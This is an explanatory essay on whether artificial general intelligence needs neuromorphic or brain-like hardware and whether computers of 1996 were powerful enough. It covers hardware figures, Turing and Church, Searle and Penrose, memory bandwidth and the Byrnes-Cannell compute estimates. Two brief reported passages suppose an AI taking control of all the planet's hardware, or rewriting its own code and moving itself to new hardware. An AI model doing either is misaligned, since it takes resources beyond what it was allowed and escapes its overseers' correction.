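# Whether general intelligence needs brain-like hardware, and whether computers of 1996 were powerful enough

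## What the two claims say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Authors differ on how capable such a machine must be. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares several definitions and settles on defining AGI as an artificial scientist. Voss (2006), an entrepreneur whose company was trying to build an AGI, required a machine that can learn any kind of task, as children do, and generalize after one or two lessons.

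The first claim is that AGI does not need hardware built like a brain, and that an ordinary digital computer would be enough with the right program. The second, which dates from about 2006, is that ordinary computers had by then been powerful enough for about a decade and that only the program was missing.

The second claim presupposes the first, because it is about conventional computers. But a person can believe that conventional chips will one day run an AGI and still deny that the chips of 1996 were fast enough. The inventor Ray Kurzweil held both opinions. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he put the requirement at 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second. This is a brain estimate, meaning an estimate of the processing speed a computer would need to match what a human brain does. He expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. IBM's Blue Gene/L, the fastest supercomputer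 in 2005, reached a hundredth of that speed, so by his estimate the computers of 1996 were too slow.

### Four degrees of "neural-style"

People use the word "neural" for both programs and circuits, and the first claim is about circuits. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Nerve cells inspired the design, but the program runs on any PC, whose circuits don't resemble nerve tissue. The PC's processor fetches data and instructions from a separate memory, does the calculations and writes the results back. This arrangement, called the von Neumann architecture, is the defining feature of conventional hardware.

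An accelerator, most commonly a graphics processor, is a conventional chip specialised for matrix arithmetic, which means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. This arithmetic takes up most of a neural network's running time. An accelerator does thousands of these operations at once, but it still has to fetch the numbers from memory.

Neuromorphic chips change the usual physical layout by putting memory and computation in the same place. Many slow units work in parallel and usually exchange spikes, brief pulses like those of nerve cells. IBM's TrueNorth chip, presented in 2014, had a million such units and 256 million connections.

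Living tissue and analog circuits are the kinds of hardware least like a PC. Researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew nerve cells on a grid of electrodes and reported in 2022 that the culture had improved at the video game Pong. Analog circuits represent a number with a continuous quantity such as a voltage, whereas a digital chip uses a string of bits.

The first claim is that general intelligence does not need neural-style hardware, meaning neuromorphic chips and living or analog tissue. An AGI that was a neural network or ran on accelerators would not refute this claim. In a comment under the blog post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), a reader makes the same distinction, classing graphics processors as von Neumann machines and the brain as neuromorphic hardware.

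The 3D graphics cards that reached home users around 1996 drew pictures by fixed routines and could not run general programs. So even if the impressive neural networks that run on modern graphics processors are a reason to accept the first claim, they don't support the second, that computers of 1996 were powerful enough.

Special hardware can also be helpful without being necessary. According to *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* (2020), most AI chips on the market handle narrow tasks with much less energy and chip area than servers do, but they don't address general intelligence in hardware. Such savings are a reason to want a special chip, but the chip would be necessary only if nobody could afford to build or power the conventional version.

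### Speed, memory and the machines of 1996

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Memory holds the program and data in immediate use. The disk holds far more but is much slower to read. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a processor can fetch from memory per second, and it often limits how fast a program runs because the processor has to wait for data.

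A typical home PC of 1996 had an Intel Pentium processor running at 100 to 166 MHz. The Pentium could finish at best about one FLOP per clock tick, and ordinary programs got only a fraction of that. Engineers and film studios bought workstations, and Digital's AlphaStation 500 was among the fastest of these. The fastest computer was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories and the American nuclear weapons programme. In December 1996, while still incomplete and running on 7,264 processors, it became the first computer to pass one trillion FLOP/s (one teraflop) on the standard Linpack test, which times how long a computer takes to solve a large set of equations.

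| Machine | Speed | Memory | Disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home PC (133 MHz Pentium) | about 130 million FLOP/s, peak | 8 to 16 megabytes | 1 to 2 gigabytes |
| Workstation (500 MHz AlphaStation) | about 1 billion FLOP/s, peak | tens to hundreds of megabytes | a few gigabytes |
| ASCI Red | about 1.06 trillion FLOP/s, measured in December 1996 | about 600 gigabytes when complete in 1997 | on the order of a terabyte |

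ASCI Red barely counts as a 1996 computer. The fastest supercomputer on the November 1996 Top500 list, the CP-PACS at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, reached about 0.37 trillion FLOP/s.

For example, a neural network with one million four-byte weights takes up 4 megabytes, so it fits in the home PC's 16 megabytes of memory. Each answer requires a multiplication and an addition for every weight, or two million FLOP, so at peak speed the processor could produce about 65 answers per second. But it must also fetch all 4 megabytes from memory for each answer. If the memory delivers 100 megabytes per second, a realistic figure for such a PC, this bandwidth limits the processor to 25 answers per second.

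If the network were ten times larger, its 40 megabytes would no longer fit in memory, and the PC would have to read most of them from disk at perhaps 4 megabytes per second. One answer would take about ten seconds, so the program would be ten times larger but about 250 times slower. Too little memory can also prevent a program from running at all, however fast the processor is. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* gives the example of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, which could not hold a vocabulary of 20,000 words without compression, even with no definitions.

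All this concerns running compute, the processing speed needed to run a finished program at a given pace. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the program by learning. A computer can be fast enough to run a program but far too slow to train it. Suppose the smaller network learns from 100,000 examples, sees each one 100 times, and needs three times as much work to learn from an example as to answer one. The PC can use the finished network to answer an example in a twenty-fifth of a second, but in training it gets through only about eight examples per second and needs two weeks for all ten million.

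### What "powerful enough" leaves open

"The computers of 1996" could mean the home PC or ASCI Red, which was about 8,000 times as fast, and the choice can decide whether they were powerful enough. *Sufficient Computation*, a blog post on whether hardware suffices for AI, puts the brain at about 10^17 bit operations per second. An ordinary computer of the post's day fell short of that by a factor of a million, and Blue Gene/L by a factor of about ten. Some writers have considered far more than a single machine. In February 1999, a member of the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, asked whether the hardware of the day could support a self-enhancing AI. Yudkowsky (1999), later a prominent writer on AI risk, answered that in the literal sense it could, given control over all the hardware on the planet and enough time to write the software.

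Suitable hardware could also have existed without being available to AI researchers. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a discussion on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, remarked that AI research never had the money for a supercomputer, since the few millions spent on the field over decades would not have bought a serious one. If "suitable hardware existed" refers to ASCI Red, no AI laboratory of 1996 could have booked it for a year of experiments.

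The required level of intelligence varies just as widely. The question Yudkowsky answered in 1999 defined superintelligence as having a thousand times as many synapses (connections between nerve cells) as a human brain, firing at a thousand times the rate. Brown (1999), replying the same day, considered only machines built to simulate neural networks. He estimated that a few billion dollars would buy the rough equivalent of one human brain but fall far short of that superintelligence. His estimate assumed simplified neurons, and he conceded that a real neuron probably does much more.

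Brown's example also shows why a claim about computing power should specify speed. He started from the CAM-Brain Machine, a special-purpose computer with 72 reprogrammable chips. It could simulate 37 million simplified neurons at roughly human speed, or 1,152 neurons at ten million updates per second. Both come to about 11 billion updates per second. The hardware fixes this total, so a user can simulate more neurons by running them more slowly, as long as the larger network fits in memory. A modest processor can therefore run very large programs if they run slowly enough. Such a slow program might not count as an AGI. Yudkowsky argued in another post that a human-level AI running a million times slower than a person would still do a great deal of good, because it could rewrite its own code or move to next year's hardware. But at that rate a minute of human thought takes almost two years,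 and few people who say that a computer was "powerful enough" have such a machine in mind.

The last distinction is between running the program and creating it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* is about how much compute it would take to run an AGI at the level of von Neumann, assuming that somebody already knows how to build and train the system and has spent a few years making it more efficient. The second claim can be read the same way, since it includes the remark that only the program was missing. Under that reading, the years from 1996 to 2006 were a hardware overhang, a period in which the computers needed for a capability exist before the program does. The overhang would end through algorithmic progress, in which better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance over time.

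Developing an AGI may take far more computing power than running it. If people can write the program by hand, they need little more computing power than it takes to run it. But if the program has to emerge from training or from thousands of failed experiments, a computer that could run it may be far too slow to develop it. Voss's definition makes the distinction between developing and running less clear, because his AGI acquires its knowledge by learning after the programmers have finished, so the computer that runs it must also handle that learning.

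These choices combine to give many different readings. On the weakest, ASCI Red could have run a finished program of modest ability very slowly. On the strongest, a home PC with 16 megabytes of memory could have both produced a human-level mind and run it at human speed. An argument for the weakest reading gives very little support to the strongest.

### The date and origin of the second claim

The date 1996 is approximate because it comes from counting back ten years from about 2006. Nick Bostrom's 1997 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gives a doubling time for processor speed of eighteen months, or as little as twelve by the most recent data. At those rates, a two-year error in the date changes the speed by a factor of 2.5 to 4, which is small compared with the gap between a PC and a supercomputer. A full decade changes it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so the claim that the computers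 of 2006 were powerful enough is far weaker than the same claim about 1996.

No one knows who first made the second claim. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that sufficient hardware existed even before 1996, but most optimists of the period were referring to the computers of their own time. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) wrote that the hardware and software technology of the time was adequate for practical AGI systems, given the right design.

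*The fallacy of bigger brains*, a blog post from January 2005, comes closer to the spirit of the claim. It argues that Google had enormous computing power and was still not "smart", so what it lacked had to be structure. The post compares the case to 3D computer games. Graphics engines had existed for decades on expensive machines, and then Doom and similar games used ingenious new algorithms to bring 3D scenes to average home computers without a hardware upgrade. The comparison is good but limited, because Doom gained much of its speed by restricting what it could draw (it could not place one room above another), and a general intelligence has less room for savings of that sort.

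In a lecture on 10 December 2005 at a Florida colloquium on the law of transhuman persons, printed early the next year, Voss said that "No fundamental technology still needs to be invented." He was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and his own company projected three to six. AGI had not arrived by December 2015. Voss had said that both the hardware and the program were at hand, so we can't tell from the missed forecast which fell short. His remark also concerned the technology of 2005 rather than that of 1996.

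Others who expected AGI within decades did not think powerful enough hardware existed in 1996. In his essay, Bostrom expected human-equivalent hardware in 2004 at the earliest. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* (March 2006) put the requirement at 10 to 10,000 trillion operations per second, depending on how closely a program would have to imitate the brain. The low end was about ten times what ASCI Red had delivered in December 1996.

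## Whether a computer unlike a brain can be intelligent at all

The usual case for thinking that AGI does not need neural-style hardware is an argument from simulation:

1. Whatever a brain does that matters for intelligent behaviour is computable, meaning that some step-by-step procedure would give the same results, or close enough.
2. A general-purpose computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory.
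3. So a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can behave as intelligently as a person, and in principle it needs no special hardware to do so.

The premise about computers rests on a theorem from 1936 and on a thesis that nobody has strictly proved but almost every logician accepts. The premise about brains is empirical, so discoveries in physics or biology could still refute it.

### What Turing proved

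The British mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know whether a single method could determine, for every formula of logic, whether it is provable. To show that no such method exists, he first had to define "method" exactly. He took as his model a clerk who calculates by rote with pencil and paper (the word "computer" then meant such a person) and reduced the clerk's work to a few simple operations. The Turing machine, as it is now known, is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol in front of it determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, a machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the last digit and moving left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank square, which it changes to 1 before stopping. This turns 1011 into 1100.

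That machine can do nothing else. But Turing proved that one universal machine can do the work of all the others. An operator writes another machine's instructions in code on the universal machine's tape, followed by the data. The universal machine looks up the instruction that applies, carries it out on the data, and repeats. Almost every modern digital computer has this basic logical design, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). The main difference is that a real computer's memory is finite, as the encyclopedia's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes.

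Turing's theorem is about Turing machines. Extending it to any step-by-step procedure requires the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. According to this thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every method that consists of a finite number of exact instructions and that a person could follow on paper without insight. Some logicians believe they can prove it. Turing thought every argument for it ultimately appealed to intuition, and the logician Stephen Kleene held that nobody could prove it because the everyday notion of a method of calculation is too vague. The evidence is nevertheless very good. Church, Turing and others defined computability in ways that looked quite different, but all the definitions cover exactly the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample.

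The Church–Turing thesis concerns only what a clerk can do by following rules, though people often cite it as if it also covered brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples of this mistake, including one from John Searle, a philosopher best known as a critic of AI. Searle wrote in 1992 that it follows trivially from the thesis that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. It would follow only if those operations amounted to a set of exact steps, which is the point in dispute.

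### Whether the brain is computable

The physicist Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could really exist, which would include brains. He presented this as a principle of physics, like the conservation of energy. A well-tested physical theory that contradicted it would refute it, though no single experiment could. He also thought that pocket calculators are possible only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that behave like addition and multiplication.

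A Turing machine cannot meet Deutsch's standard of perfect simulation if the world is as classical physics describes it. A quantity such as a voltage varies continuously, so it has more possible values than there are finite inputs, and the machine has to round it off. For this reason philosophers usually discuss a weaker thesis, that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Even this is an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying the standard wave equation can start from a computable state and later behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. No one knows whether such a starting state is physically possible.

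The argument from simulation requires only that a computer can imitate brains closely enough to preserve intelligent behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than a thesis about all of physics. Rounding errors are unlikely to matter. Heat and the random opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane constantly disturb a nerve cell's voltage, so a person who thinks reliably can't be depending on the twentieth decimal place of that voltage. If the randomness is useful to the brain, a computer can use random numbers too.

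If a computer only has to reproduce behaviour over a limited time, computability is provable, but the proof has no practical use. Consider a conversation of up to 1,000 characters typed on a keyboard with 30 keys. The number of possible conversations is finite, so in principle a very simple program could look up a sensible reply to each in a table. But the table would need about 10^1,477 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The premise about brains is interesting only if it means that a program of manageable size exists. The main reason to believe this is that the brain is of manageable size and neuroscientists have found nothing in its parts that a computer could not approximate.

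### McCarthy's answer

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) considered whether computers are the right kind of machine to make intelligent. He answered that people can program a computer to simulate any kind of machine. He said many researchers had invented other kinds of machines, hoping they would be intelligent in ways that computer programs could not be. But the researchers usually simulated their inventions on a computer first and came to doubt that the new machines were worth building. Because the industry had spent many billions of dollars making computers faster, a rival machine would have to be very fast to outperform a computer simulating it.

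Only McCarthy's opening remark is about what is possible in principle, and the rest is about habits and money. He named no inventors and gave no figures, and his economic point depends on the cost of simulating the particular rival hardware, which can be high for detailed neural circuits. Still, his observation means that if a simulation of proposed special hardware is no more intelligent than other programs, the inventor has to explain why the physical version would be.

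McCarthy also didn't think an AI had to imitate a brain. He wrote that researchers are free to use methods that nobody has observed in people. The argument from simulation uses a simulated brain to show that at least one suitable program exists, but a program designed on other principles might be far smaller and faster. So even if the objection that nobody will ever simulate a whole brain is correct, it doesn't show that AGI needs neural-style hardware.

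### Birds, aircraft and flight simulators

In philosophy, multiple realizability is the idea that different materials can perform the same function. An abacus, a set of brass gears and a silicon chip can all add. If intelligence is like addition in this respect, it depends on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) identified this as the basic assumption of the view he was attacking, which holds that the mind is related to the brain as a program is to the hardware that runs it.

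People who think a computer unlike a brain can be intelligent often point to aircraft, which fly without feathers or flapping wings. Aircraft show that engineers can reproduce a natural ability without copying the animal that has it or matching everything the animal can do, such as landing on a branch. But flight is easy to define without mentioning birds, as staying in the air and going somewhere. The comparison assumes that intelligence has a similar definition, and people disagree far more about what intelligence is than about what flying is. The comparison also overlooks that aircraft and birds both stay up because air flows around a wing. Engineers discarded the feathers and kept the aerodynamics, but nobody has yet shown which features of the brain are essential to intelligence and which can be discarded. And because an aircraft is not a computer, its success is evidence that other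 materials can reproduce a natural ability, but not that computation can.

Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist, turns the last point into an argument against computers. In The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston*, he describes a trainee pilot who flies from Melbourne to London in a simulator, climbs out and is still in Melbourne. Similarly, a computer that runs an accurate model of fire does not burst into flames. Hales argues that people in every other area of science accept that a model of a natural phenomenon is different from the phenomenon, and that only in AGI research do they expect the model to be the real thing. He blames this mistake for the failure to produce an AGI since the 1950s. He would rather follow the Wright brothers, who flew first and worked out the detailed physics afterwards. He plans to build inorganic brain tissue from the materials of the chip industry.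 The tissue would physically reproduce the spikes of nerve cells and the electromagnetic fields through which, on his account, the cells also influence one another.

The reply is that some simulations produce the same result as the thing they simulate. When a PC simulates a pocket calculator and multiplies 7 by 8, it displays the actual product, 56, which a shopkeeper can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on physical computation that "simulate" has two senses. A computer can simulate another computer by computing the same function, or it can simulate the weather by producing an approximate description of it. Simulating flight or fire is like simulating the weather, because a description doesn't provide the movement or heat that people want. Intellectual work produces proofs, diagnoses, translations and plans, which a machine can deliver as symbols. Where the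 work requires a body, the computer can control motors, as an autopilot controls a real aircraft.

Hales may still be right that most models of the brain omit something important, such as the fields between cells. But physicists routinely calculate electromagnetic fields on conventional computers, so a more detailed simulation could fix the omission. The decades of failure are also weak evidence, because computers that were too slow or programs that were not good enough would explain them equally well.

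### Understanding and consciousness

Searle's objection is different because he grants that a computer can behave intelligently. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He follows rules in English for which Chinese characters to pass out in response to those that come in, identifying the characters only by their shapes. To the people outside, the incoming characters are stories and questions, and his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. But Searle understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, he concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

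Searle discussed the replies he had heard most often. One was that the man is only part of a system, and that the man, rules and paper together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle replied that the camera would only send more characters into the room, and that the man would not know where they came from.

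The reply closest to the argument from simulation is that the program could imitate every nerve cell in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle answered by replacing the rule book with a network of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse and the man opens and closes the valves in the right order. The system gives correct answers, but Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In his view, such a simulation copies only the pattern of the brain's activity and leaves out its causal powers, the physical capacities by which the brain produces understanding.

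Searle's answers depend heavily on the fact that the man in the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, but critics can respond that no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head does either. If a brain can understand things that its parts do not, the man's ignorance proves little about the system he belongs to. Searle replied that this response assumes that the system understands. He did not explain what causal powers he thought understanding requires or how to test a machine for them, so neither side can settle the matter by experiment.

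Who is right makes little difference to the question of hardware, however. Searle wrote that he had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind, and his thought experiment assumes perfect performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises his broader conclusion as the view that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate. The definition of AGI concerns only the work a machine can do, so a good enough simulation qualifies whether or not it understands anything. A machine might also prove theorems and run a company without being conscious. It would still be an AGI, though its lack of experiences would matter greatly for how people ought to treat it.

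In his 1980 paper, Searle also left open whether a machine could think without living tissue. He wrote that a manufactured machine could think if it had the right causal powers. He considered it an empirical question whether some other chemistry could supply them, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. McCarthy reported him as holding that the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent, but Searle did not argue that in the paper.

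### Physics that no computer can imitate

Of the three critics, only the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies that the brain's behaviour is computable. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later books, starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. A mathematician who knows that the rules are sound can nevertheless see that the statement is true. If all her own reasoning followed some set of rules that she knew to be sound, she could construct the corresponding statement and see that it was true, although her reasoning was supposedly limited to rules that could not prove it. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not computable. Since brains have it, he argued, they must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he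 expected to find this process in a future theory that connects quantum mechanics with gravity.

If he is right, the argument from simulation fails for behaviour as well as for consciousness. But the step from Gödel's theorem to human insight is doubtful. McCarthy replied that people can't guarantee that they will solve every problem in these areas of mathematics either. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent set of rules can prove, but real mathematicians make mistakes. To go beyond her own rules, a mathematician would have to know what they were and that they were sound, and nobody knows this about a human brain. A computer program that guesses, checks its guesses and is sometimes wrong is in the same position.

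The physics is also speculative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several designs for a hypercomputer, a device that would compute what no Turing machine can, and finds that nobody has shown any of them to be buildable and reliable. One design would send a computer on an endless journey through a specially curved region of spacetime, perhaps near a huge rotating black hole, while its user takes a shorter route and receives the result after a finite time. Another is a neural network whose weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits. Analog circuits work with continuous quantities, but one running this network would surpass a Turing machine only if the weights were themselves uncomputable and the circuit held them with unlimited precision, which no physical circuit is known to do. The kinds of neural network that have practical uses compute nothing that a Turing machine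 cannot.

Penrose could still be right, because whether all physical processes are computable remains an open question. But his argument does not favor neuromorphic chips over ordinary computers. Engineers design these chips with computer simulations, and the circuits use no unknown physics. If insight depended on a non-computable process, existing neuromorphic chips would lack it just as a PC does.

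### Time and cost

A more modest suggestion is that the brain is some kind of quantum computer. A conventional computer could still imitate such a brain, because Deutsch showed that his universal quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. However, the quantum computer can perform certain tasks faster, so the imitation might take an impossibly long time.

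Universality does not prevent such delays. The extended Church–Turing thesis is a separate proposal about efficiency. In one version, if any device can solve a problem in a certain number of steps, a Turing machine can solve it in that number raised to some fixed power. This is an empirical claim that quantum computers may refute. Even where it is true, the delay can be severe. If the power is two, a million steps become a trillion.

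Turing remarked that a disciplined person with paper, a pencil and an eraser is in effect a universal machine. Such a person could therefore run an AGI program by hand, given enough paper. The argument from simulation is as valid for this person as for a supercomputer, although the person would be much slower. At one calculation per second, and using Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations per second for the brain, the person would need more than 300 million years to simulate one second of human thought.

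## Whether brain-like chips are needed in practice

A clerk with enough paper could run an AGI program, but too slowly for it to be useful. Brain-like chips would be necessary in practice if conventional computers needed centuries, or the output of a power station, to do an hour's thinking, even though a universal machine can imitate those chips. The main reason to expect such inefficiency is that conventional computers keep memory separate from the processor, unlike brains.

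### The trip to memory and back

For each connection in a neural network, a conventional processor fetches the weight from a separate memory chip, waits for it to arrive, and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. The processor's own memory holds only a fraction of a large network, so it discards each weight to make room for another and has to fetch them all again the next time the network runs.

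This traffic limits today's AI more than arithmetic does, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model, has eight billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming graphics card, fetches about 10^12 bytes per second and does up to 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. For each token, it takes about 16 milliseconds to fetch the weights and only a fifth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time.

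A chip's attainable speed is the smaller of its peak speed in FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the program does for each byte it fetches. The RTX 4090 reaches its peak only if the program does at least 83 operations per byte. When the chip generates text for one user, it does about one operation per byte, because each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition.

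The chip is more efficient when it can use a weight several times before discarding it. It can do this by applying each weight to all the words of a user's question at once, or to many users' conversations. But each conversation also has its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which the chip has to reread for each new token. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B would need a cache of 17.2 gigabytes, which is more memory than its weights take up.

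Fetching data also uses far more energy than calculating. Patel and Singh put the energy for one 64-bit fetch from separate memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the energy for one arithmetic operation on the chip at a few picojoules.

A synapse avoids the trip because it stores its strength where it acts. When a spike arrives, the synapse changes the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on that strength, and the cell adds up the changes from all its synapses. The synapses can all work at the same time, and one that receives no spike does almost nothing.

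Neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement. Intel's Loihi 2 has about 120 small cores. Each core keeps the weights for its units in its own memory and sends the results straight to other cores. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in a machine called Hala Point, which has a total memory bandwidth of 16 × 10^15 bytes per second, as much as 16,000 RTX 4090s.

### One graphics card or a hundred

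In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI as capable as John von Neumann at human speed. He used the number of spikes that reach the brain's synapses each second to set a generous upper limit on the compute needed of 10^14 FLOP/s, which is about the card's peak speed.

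Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and AI hardware, objected that the card reaches this peak only on dense tables of numbers. The brain's wiring is sparse, meaning most pairs of cells have no synapse between them. A graphics card can run a sparse network by filling in the missing connections with zeros and multiplying everything. Cannell estimated that this would take 10^15 connections, updated 100 times per second, or 10^17 FLOP/s. The card can instead fetch only the connections that exist. Each operation then needs about one byte from memory, and the card can't reuse that byte, so 10^14 operations per second require 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 fetches only 10^12 bytes per second, so the job would take about 100 cards.

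Cannell's figure covers bandwidth but not storage. At one byte each, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, and 100 of the cards hold only 2.4 terabytes. A computer engineer who commented under the post worked from 68 trillion synapses. He calculated that 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre cards would have enough arithmetic speed, but that storing the weights would take about 960. He guessed that the complete machine would cost $50 million.

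Byrnes replied that an AGI program doesn't need anything that corresponds to individual synapses. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock ticks, but simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them takes vastly longer. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console that ran at about 3 MHz. A perfect imitation of the console was hard to run at full speed on a 3,000 MHz PC, while rougher imitations had played the same games well on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guessed that a programmer who understood the brain's methods could use about 100 times less computation than simulating its cells would take, though he said he was giving no justification for that number.

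A program can save memory in a similar way. In the part of the brain that handles vision, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably each have to learn separately to detect edges, because a synapse works only where it is. A program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. The engineer objected that every processing unit on a parallel chip needs its own copy, so this saves less fast memory than it seems to.

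Byrnes estimated that everything an adult brain has learned would fit in 10 gigabytes, and later raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes. The card could read 10 gigabytes 100 times per second, but 100 gigabytes would not fit in its memory. He also doubted that people consult everything they know for each thought. Someone may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing from their school days until a friend reminds them of it, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any given moment.

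Cannell answered that if a network compresses its knowledge, it has to process much more of what it has stored to answer any one question. In his view, the brain has so many synapses partly because a large, sparse network does less work per thought.

Byrnes and Cannell compared the brain with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020. Byrnes estimated that the brain's language areas use about ten times as many operations for a thought as GPT-3 uses for something comparable. Cannell calculated that the two use roughly the same number, but he noted that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data. On either calculation, the brain's extra synapses don't save it many operations, which favors Byrnes. But a "thought" is very loosely defined, and GPT-3 was far from an AGI.

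Nobody can tell who is right without the program, and Byrnes now regards memory bandwidth as one reason his estimate could be wrong. But neither man's estimate implies that neural-style hardware is necessary. At the 2022 launch price of $1,600, a hundred gaming cards cost $160,000. Even the engineer's $50 million is small compared with what the five largest technology companies invested in data centers in 2025. Patel and Singh, citing the International Energy Agency, put that at more than $400 billion. If Cannell is right, an AGI on conventional chips would cost much more than Byrnes hopes, but a large company could still afford it.

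### What the bottleneck means for 1996

Cannell also noted that the problem was much milder in older computers. Around 2022, a graphics processor could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only 10^12 bytes per second from memory, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. He wrote that the ratio was close to 1 to 1 for much of the era before graphics processors, as it is in a neuromorphic computer. The home PC of 1996 fits his description, with a peak of about 130 million FLOP/s and memory that delivered perhaps 100 megabytes per second.

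FLOP/s figures therefore make the computers of 1996 look worse at this kind of work than they were. The RTX 4090 does arithmetic about 640,000 times as fast as that PC, but it fetches data only about 10,000 times as fast. A program that uses each byte just once is limited by how fast the computer fetches data, so it would run only about 10,000 times as fast on the RTX 4090.

If ASCI Red also fetched about one byte per FLOP, its memory bandwidth was about 10^12 bytes per second, the same as the gaming card's. A program that did little arithmetic on each byte might then have run about as fast on ASCI Red, the best computer of 1996, as on a gaming PC of 2022. It would probably have run more slowly on ASCI Red, because each of the machine's thousands of processors had fast access only to its own share of the memory, and the program would have lost time whenever the processors exchanged data.

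If Cannell is right about the brain, none of this helps much, because fetching 10^14 bytes per second would have taken about 100 ASCI Reds or a million home PCs.

### The electricity bill

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and people who favor neuromorphic chips often point to this efficiency. Byrnes calculated that a computer using 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same work would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, or a bit more with cooling. That is less than the minimum wage where he lives, so he thought hardly anyone would notice the difference.

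A machine that is connected to the grid and does the work of a paid employee therefore does not need brain-like chips, provided that the inefficiency is about a thousandfold. If it were a millionfold, the electricity would cost $2,000 an hour, and only exceptionally valuable work would justify the expense. The calculation also does not apply to a walking robot, which could not carry enough batteries to supply 20 kilowatts for long.

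Efficient chips could determine how many AGIs there are, even if the first one doesn't need them. The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency figures that Patel and Singh report. That much electricity would run about 2.8 million of Byrnes's 20-kilowatt machines all year. A hundred million of the machines would use more than half of the electricity the world generates.

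Electricity may also be the smallest part of the cost. ASCI Red cost roughly $50 million, which is more than $1,000 an hour over five years of continuous use, excluding electricity.

### Special machines and the mass market

If brain-like hardware's only advantage is being cheaper or faster, it has to keep that advantage as ordinary chips improve, which specialized machines failed to do for decades.

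In *Parallel vs Serial Computing*, a message to a mailing list, Clements (2002) described working in the early 1970s for a company that had built a refrigerator-sized parallel machine for processing images. The machine was expensive to develop and needed a second computer to operate it. A potential customer read the company's published papers and wrote a simulation of the machine. On a CDC 7600, the fastest general-purpose computer of the time, the simulation ran faster than the machine itself. Clements concluded that special hardware usually fails commercially because ordinary computers can do the same work in software within about two years.

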